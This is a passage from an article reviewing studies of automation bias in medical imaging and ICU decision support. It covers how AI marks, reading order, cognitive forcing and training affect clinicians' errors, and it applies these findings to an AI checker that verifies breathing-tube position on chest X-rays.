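A mark may also lead people to stop searching too soon. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested this with 163 people, most recruited online. Each image contained 12 faint letters on a noisy background made to resemble breast tissue. Participants had to decide whether the letters included a T or were all Ls. Some participants saw a red circle around one letter on many of the images. For one group, the circle was on the T in 75% of the images that contained one, and for another group in 25%.

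| Group | T found when circled | T found when the circle was on another letter |
|---|---|---|
| Circle usually right (75%) | 89% | 42% |
| Circle usually wrong (25%) | 84% | 62% |

Participants who never saw circles found 63% of the Ts. Compared with them, participants who saw usually reliable circles did much better when the circle was right and much worse when it was wrong. Unreliable circles in the wrong place made almost no difference. Nobody had told the participants how accurate the circles were, so they must have learned it from experience. Relying on the usually reliable circles was sensible on average, since that group found 78% of all Ts.

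An earlier experiment on computer marks had less favourable results. Ridley reports in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* that readers searched images less completely when they had marks, and that losses on unmarked targets roughly cancelled their gains on marked ones. *The message matters* cites similar results for mammograms. When the software fails to mark a cancer or marks the wrong area, people miss more cancers than they would without it.

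### More time on the tumour, less on the rest

Gommers and colleagues tracked 12 breast radiologists as they read mammograms with and without AI. The mammograms came from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The AI gave each examination a risk category and could mark suspicious regions, each with a score from 1 to 100.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cancers from healthy breasts (0.5 is chance) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
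| Time spent looking at the tumour | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time until first looking at the tumour | 3.4 s | 3.8 s |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. With AI, the radiologists looked at tumours for about 23% longer and covered about 14% less of the breast. They didn't find the tumours any sooner, perhaps because they had to turn on the region markers and had often begun searching before they did.

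Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI has marked the right place. But radiologists who spend less time on the rest of the breast also have less time to find any cancer the AI has missed there. The average covers all 150 examinations, so it can't show what happened when the AI missed a cancer. Gommers told RSNA that low AI scores probably reassured the radiologists and helped them move faster through normal examinations. If so, a low score had much the same effect as the green borders that made Danish eye doctors speed up.

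The radiologists searched less of the breast when they used the AI, but that doesn't prove they relied on it too much. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out that the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it. They must have rejected some of its good advice.

Marks don't always narrow the search either. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer, but they also covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs and spent 4.9 seconds longer on each film. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* reports a similar pattern for CT scans of the bowel, where marks drew readers' eyes to growths sooner but made the reading take longer.

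The chest radiologists may have searched more widely with the boxes because they knew the boxes were only 80% accurate. Another possible reason is that they read the films with boxes first and may have hurried through the same films the second time.

The gaze data may also partly explain the results of the radiologist who did badly whenever the AI was wrong, both with false boxes and with unmarked nodules. This radiologist's answers matched the boxes on 95% of all films, compared with 71% and 77% for the other two. On correctly marked films, this radiologist typically spent 5 seconds and covered 53% of the lungs, while the others spent 13 to 15 seconds and covered 74% and 86%. The boxes probably didn't cause the short search, since this radiologist was just as quick without them. A reader who searches little may have less evidence of their own to weigh against the AI's.

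### When the AI misses a cancer

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) separated the AI's errors from its correct answers. It is the conference summary of a study that *Radiology* published in July 2026. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

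The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something harmless in 14 healthy women. It correctly marked 26 cancers and left six healthy women's mammograms unmarked.

| AI's error | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | Cancers detected by the median reader | 71% | 39% |
| Missed cancer | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
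| False alarm | Healthy women correctly cleared by the median reader | 21% | 39% |
| False alarm | Length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

Without AI, the median reader found 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI missed. With AI, the median fell to between five and six, so wrong advice reduced correct detections by nearly half.

Accounts of the study differ on whether the shorter fixations occurred with missed cancers or false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports them for missed cancers. The conference summary reports them for false alarms, as does the passage from the *Radiology* paper quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. According to the same passage, readers' fixations didn't change when the AI was right.

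Taib and colleagues take the less frequent fixations on missed cancers as a sign that readers searched less hard. But the difference was only about one fixation over a 30-second reading, which seems too small to account for four or five lost cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it, which would be a decision error. An average fixation rate can't distinguish that from a search that never reached the cancer.

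Every reader used the AI in the second round, so the results could also be explained by readers having become more reluctant to call women back for tests. Greater reluctance would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, as they did. It would also have led them to call back fewer of the 26 women whose cancers the AI had marked. General reluctance can't explain the similar rise in missed cancers that Bernstein and colleagues found with chest X-rays, because their radiologists also sent more healthy patients for scans when the AI wrongly called them abnormal.

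### Are false alarms less harmful?

Hall concludes that false alarms pose a comparatively low risk to radiologists' judgement. But of the healthy women whose mammograms the AI had marked, the median reader in this study cleared only 39% and would have called back the other 61%. These mammograms were evidently difficult, since readers working alone had cleared only 21%.

Surprisingly, a false mark still made readers more likely to give the right answer, perhaps because the software's threshold for marking a region was low. On one healthy woman's mammogram, it marked three regions, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. Readers may find a score of 35 out of 100 on a worrying spot reassuring, so some of the false marks in this study could have made them less suspicious. A red tube overlay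 isn't graded in this way, so physicians might not dismiss a false one as easily.

Other experiments have found more harm from false alarms. False boxes lowered the accuracy of all three radiologists in Matsumoto and colleagues' study, and false aneurysm marks misled inexperienced readers. *The message matters* also cites several mammography studies in which wrong prompts led readers to call back more healthy women. The evidence that clinicians cope well with false alarms is therefore mixed. Harm from AI misses appears more consistently. A clinician can check a false box and find only a harmless rib, but when the AI misses a cancer, there is no box to check.

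The *Radiology* paper's advice to developers, as quoted by AuntMinnie, is to reduce misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms, but not to add more marks. Readings took a median of 25 seconds when the AI showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, although mammograms with many marks may have been harder to read anyway. Lowering an existing AI's threshold reduces misses but adds marks, so following both parts of the advice requires a more accurate AI.

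### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

If clinicians use explanations to catch errors, they should look at them more when the advice is wrong. Researchers at Imperial College London tested this in a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the doses recommended by a supposed AI, with four explanations, and the physicians could revise their own.

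The recommended dose was safe for four patients and dangerously high or low for two. The explanations covered how much better the AI rated its advice than the alternatives, how the dose would affect the patient's risk of death, and which patient data and past cases had most influenced the advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eyes the equipment could track. The physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the increase was on the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real increase of that size.

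There was also no sign that looking helped. For each decision, the researchers measured the AI's influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A physician who first chose 100 ml an hour, saw a recommendation of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. The number of fixations had no clear relationship with this score, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. Physicians gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings didn't match how much they had looked at each one.

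However, the explanations had little chance to help in this experiment because, for each patient, the researchers showed the same ones whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A physician could notice that an explanation didn't fit a dangerous dose, but the error didn't change the explanation itself. By contrast, a physician who looks closely can spot a misplaced carina mark.

Physicians still recognised most of the unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 38 physicians together said they would stop 83% of the AI's unsafe dose recommendations from going to the patient automatically. Including requests for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%. The physicians also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

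After seeing unsafe advice, the physicians didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor any more than they did after safe advice. They had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so they could probably reject an extreme recommendation by comparing it with the dose they had chosen. This kind of check would be less effective for tubes, because a displayed distance that is wrong by 1 cm can still look ordinary.

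### Green overlays and the rest of the film

Like a cancer the AI leaves unmarked, a wrong green overlay gives the clinician no reason to look again. A tube overlay draws the tube, and some displays also mark the carina, but green may discourage the physician from checking those marks, especially in a unit where nearly all green verdicts are right. Moher and colleagues' results suggest that people search least carefully beyond a cue when they have learned to trust it.

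A rough calculation shows how many misplaced tubes physicians could miss because of green overlays. Suppose that 1,000 tubes include 112 misplaced ones, the same share as at UCLA, and that the software catches 98 and colours 14 green. If physicians would recognise 71% of those 14 without AI but only 39% with a green overlay, as with the mammograms, they would miss four or five more with the overlay. The red overlays would offset this if they raised physicians' detection of the other 98 by about 5 percentage points. The software could help more patients than it harmed and still cause a few serious oversights. Physicians might recognise misplaced tubes more or less often than radiologists recognise these cancers, so these figures indicate only the likely scale.

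*Chest radiographs of cardiac devices (Part 1)* advises radiologists to check the X-ray for complications as well as the position of each device. One such complication, a pneumothorax, may appear only as a thin line near the edge of the lung, well away from the tube drawn by the AI. No published experiment appears to have tested whether tube overlays make clinicians miss such findings.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. A tube overlay gives no information about the lungs, so a physician has little reason to treat it as an all-clear for them. In Moher and colleagues' experiment, circles that were usually wrong did little harm to the search for other letters. But Moher and colleagues also cite earlier work by Moher in which a conspicuous object that was never the target still made people stop searching sooner and miss more targets. A bright green line down the middle of the chest could have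 the same effect, even on a physician who knows it marks only the tube.

An experiment could settle this by showing clinicians the same films with and without the overlay, including some with a pneumothorax, and asking them to report everything they find. It would need many readers. In *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography*, five readers detected between 72% and 95% of pneumothoraces on ordinary intensive care films. The best of them detected only 80% when reading the same films again. If the second reading had included a tube overlay, it would have been easy to blame the overlay for the whole drop.

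## Experience, reading order and training

The same false mark can mislead one reader and not another, partly because they differ in experience. Hospitals can't quickly make their staff more experienced, but they can change when clinicians see the AI's answer and what they learn about its errors.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

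| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, and experience mattered only when it was wrong. A hospital that tested software only on images the software reads correctly would therefore not see that junior staff were at greater risk. Experience gave limited protection. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

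The table compares mammograms that had correct AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. It includes no readings without AI, and the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms unaided, so not all of these errors were necessarily due to over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the ten correct suggestions at the start also served to establish the system's credibility. The errors occurred even though the interface marked the image with a heatmap.

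A later experiment also measured how much trust depended on the quality of the advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Advanced residents' accuracy barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

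The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median was 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage group. The advanced residents' trust therefore had much better resolution, in Lee and See's sense. But the wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, which made them easier to recognise than a carina drawn 1 cm too low. The residents read descriptions and did not have to find anything on an image.

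AI can both help and mislead inexperienced readers the most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. But they also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 false marks, compared with 9 when they read the same spots without AI.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 17 comparisons of how much AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts. In nine, the two groups benefited about equally; in six, non-experts benefited more; and in two, experts did. How much anyone benefits depends on how well they would do alone, how good the AI is and how often they accept its advice.

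### Radiologists and other physicians

Years of practice differ from skill at a particular task. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from chest X-rays and written advice, which was right for six patients and wrong for two. Radiologists had written all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI.

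Wrong advice reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among non-specialists. The radiologists were more accurate to begin with and remained so.

| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times | 27.5% | 41.7% |

Gaube and colleagues call the physicians in the bottom row "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that a physician is susceptible. By the table's figures, radiologists were right on about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance on each case, about 25% would get both wrong by luck, close to the 27.5% observed. The same calculation for the other physicians gives about 39%, compared with 41.7% observed. A hospital could not use such a short test to identify staff who need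 supervision.

Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet they followed it just as often. They also rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than right advice on a seven-point scale, compared with only 0.4 points lower for the other physicians. Many radiologists evidently had doubts that they did not act on. Similarly, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that examiners who wrongly changed a decision after bad AI guidance tended to be less confident. A display or a training course could encourage clinicians to treat such doubt as a reason to measure again.

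Two years later, the same group tested whether marks on the image help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), 223 physicians saw some X-rays with arrows pointing to the abnormality and others without them. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians. The 3.4-point gain among radiologists was not statistically significant, perhaps because their accuracy was already close to the maximum.

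The non-radiologists reached 86.8% with arrows and advice labelled as AI, about the same as the 88.0% that radiologists reached with advice labelled as human and no arrows. This is encouraging for intensive care, where physicians often have to act before a radiologist has read the film.

However, all the advice in this experiment was correct, and the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the physician agreed with the advice. A physician who accepted everything without looking would have scored 100%. The results therefore can't show whether the arrows helped physicians see the abnormality or made the advice more persuasive. The arrows hardly changed physicians' confidence in their diagnoses.

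### What this means for intensive care

Like the internal and emergency physicians, intensive care physicians have less training in reading X-rays than radiologists. But they check tube positions often, as radiologists do, and assessing a tube's depth involves fewer judgements than making a diagnosis. They also know how the intubation went and can examine the patient.

The experiments suggest that drawn landmarks would help non-radiologists more than radiologists, and that a wrong drawing would mislead non-radiologists more often. The Oxford results fit the first prediction, since only the intensive care readers improved significantly. But junior and middle-grade doctors gained about equally, so seniority may be a poor guide to who needs the overlay.

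The radiologist's later report is a weaker safeguard if the radiologist sees the same overlay. Making clear which opinion came from the software may help. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly when a wrong first opinion came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. A radiologist may be less inclined to question the result if they assume a colleague checked the tube carefully than if they know the colleague accepted a green verdict.

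### Reading before seeing the AI

Clinicians who read the image before seeing the AI's output can compare the two readings. If they measure 2.5 cm and the display gives 3.5 cm, they have a reason to look at the carina again. Seeing 3.5 cm and a green overlay first gives them no prompt to measure. However, clinicians who read first may anchor on their own reading instead of the AI's.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own answers before the AI's appeared, and could then revise them.

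| Measure | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |
| Average time per X-ray | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

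Answering before seeing the AI's answer made the radiologists less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They did 4 points better than the other group when the AI was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance, and overall accuracy hardly differed. The AI alone scored 94%, so both groups would have done better by following it more closely.

The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. For most findings, this arrangement was close to having no AI. It reduced over-reliance mainly because the radiologists used the AI less overall.

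The experiment also measured the effect of a warning symbol. The AI displayed its confidence in every finding but added a red triangle only at 60% or above. Findings scored at 59% and 60% are almost the same, yet radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the cut-off than one just below it. The difference was 11 points when radiologists answered first. A tube display has a similar cut-off at 3 cm, and a physician who has already measured the tube may be less swayed by the colour.

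Reading order made little difference for findings that needed urgent care. Radiologists reported 67% of the urgent findings the AI had flagged when they saw its answers from the start, and 65% when they gave their own answers first. A misplaced breathing tube is also urgent, so reading order could matter less for tubes than the averages suggest.

Other evidence for reading the image before seeing the AI's answer is mixed. In Pesapane and colleagues' mammogram experiment, radiologists moved to the altered category almost as often when they had answered first as when they saw it from the start. The one study of reading order in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found better performance when the AI's answer came first.

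In MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial, readers looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks and then with them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard double reading, and nearly halved the reading workload. Reading without the marks first can therefore work in routine practice. The trial can't show whether that order caused the benefit, because the comparison group had no AI and the AI's risk score also determined whether one or two people read each examination.

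### Making people decide or wait

Answering first is one form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick decisions so that people have to think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

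Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. The others had to click to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds while a message stated that the AI was processing the image. The results combine these three designs, which did not differ measurably from each other.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
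| Correct on cases where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter and more than tripled correct answers on cases the AI got wrong. People still did far worse on those cases than people who had no AI, and overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was right on three quarters of the cases, and we can infer from the figures that accuracy on those fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. In a hospital, cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevents are more dangerous than the ones it adds.

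Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their trust in the system and desire to use it were slightly lower, but not significantly. Participants who trusted or liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This is another reason not to choose a display by asking staff which they prefer.

Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output rated its effect on their speed less favourably than the other group did (2.5 versus 4.2 out of 7), although both groups took about the same time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reconsidering a decision already made feels like an interruption.

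### Why delay fits badly with a tube check

Reading a case before seeing the AI's opinion can also take longer. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial of AI as a first or second opinion in diagnosis, clinicians spent an average of 631 seconds per case when the AI's opinion came first and 688 seconds when it came second. The 57-second difference was not statistically significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant after the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. All six had been assigned to consult the AI second, which suggests that hospitals can't assume staff will keep to a prescribed order.

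A tube check usually takes much less time than these cases, so a fixed delay would lengthen it by a larger proportion. A 30-second wait would nearly double the 36 seconds that the Oxford readers spent on each film. If the tube has entered one lung, the patient may be losing oxygen during the wait, and the delay doesn't help a physician who has already spotted the problem.

A slow result may also arrive after the decision. *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use* (2026) describes fracture software in an emergency department whose results came about eight minutes late on average, by which time staff might already have decided what to do or asked a senior colleague. UCLA's overlay had a milder version of this problem, because physicians who had already read the film had to return to it to benefit from the AI.

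A better design for checking tube position would have the physician tap "too high", "correct" or "too low", then show the overlay immediately. Physicians have to look at the film anyway, so this would add only a second or two. It would also give the hospital the physicians' unaided answers, which were missing at UCLA. Physicians would need a way to skip the question in urgent cases.

Many radiologists may already form an opinion before consulting the AI. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), several described reading a chest X-ray, forming an opinion, consulting the AI and then returning to the film. These are self-reports, and the radiologists may work differently when they have a queue of films waiting.

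The single tap wouldn't stop physicians from ignoring good advice. The software could prompt them to look again only when their answer differs from its own, ideally by enlarging the area around the drawn carina. Fogliato and colleagues propose asking for a written reason when a radiologist disagrees with a high-confidence AI result on a critical finding. That could backfire, because radiologists in Bernstein and colleagues' study accepted more false alarms when they knew the AI's result would stay on file. Asking for a reason after every disagreement, whichever answer the physician finally chooses, would put less pressure on physicians to accept the AI's answer.

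### A tutorial that improved understanding

*The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (Ewals, 2024) tested two tutorials for AI that finds lung nodules on CT scans and estimates whether they are cancerous. Both used three scans to illustrate the AI's abilities and its typical errors, including false alarms and missed nodules. One only presented this information, while the other also asked four questions and gave feedback on the answers.

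The 20 participants, mostly radiologists, then assessed seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. Half saw the AI's findings, estimate and confidence. The other half also saw an explanation that described each nodule's size, density, edges and location. Two expert radiologists had secretly supplied it.

The tutorials improved understanding of what the AI could and couldn't do. The average score on an 11-question test rose from 5.7 to 8.6, with no measurable difference between the two tutorial versions. Using the AI on seven more scans did not raise the score further. Trust did not change significantly after the tutorials, but it later fell among those who saw explanations. Some of them had noticed that nodules with similar descriptions received different cancer estimates. That loss of trust may have been appropriate, because the explanations revealed a real inconsistency.

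Neither the type of tutorial nor the explanations measurably changed how often participants used the advice. Across 140 assessments, participants changed the number of nodules in 27, the estimated cancer risk in 32 and the recommended follow-up in 12. Seven of the 12 follow-up changes corrected a mistake and one introduced a mistake. Everyone took a tutorial, so the experiment didn't test whether having one affects reliance. With only ten people in each group, it could also have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the tutorials.

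Participants usually became more confident after seeing the AI's output, even though they left most assessments unchanged. Better understanding did not stop the AI's output from reassuring them.

### Training on the errors clinicians will meet

Clinicians are unlikely to learn about a tube checker's dangerous errors through ordinary use. The radiologist's report contradicted only three "Found" messages during the UCLA evaluation, so most physicians would have seen no more than one wrong green verdict, and might not have recognised it.

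Long use may instead increase acceptance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of its positive findings, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully. A similar rise in acceptance would be worrying with UCLA's tube checker, whose alerts were wrong more often than right.

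Training could put many rare errors into one short session. Gaube and colleagues suggest a calibration phase, with selected cases that demonstrate a system's strengths and weaknesses. For a tube checker, these could include:

- a carina drawn too low, with a tube that is too deep and a green verdict
- wires that hide the carina and cause a false alert
- a tip at 2.9 cm, where red and green are almost equally likely
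- a well-measured tube in a patient whose neck is bent back.

Physicians would classify each film, see the overlay, decide whether to accept it and then learn the right answer. This training would aim to teach them when to measure again, because a general warning that the AI makes mistakes could also lower their trust in its correct verdicts.

There is little direct evidence that training helps clinicians trust AI appropriately. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limits early, and Conti and colleagues call for targeted training in breast imaging. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, which covers 45 studies up to May 2025, found that education about AI did not change clinicians' trust. None of those studies gave clinicians feedback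 on their performance. Some experiments did the opposite of training readers on AI errors, with Dratsch and colleagues starting with ten correct suggestions and the aneurysm researchers showing readers five correct findings to build their trust.

A useful trial would randomly assign physicians to practise on the software's errors or to spend the same time on an ordinary introduction. Both groups would then read new films, with enough wrong verdicts to measure RAIR and RSR separately. Some errors should be of a kind the training did not cover, to test whether physicians have learned to check the landmarks or only to recognise a few familiar mistakes. A second test several months later would show whether they still check the landmarks after a long run of correct green verdicts.
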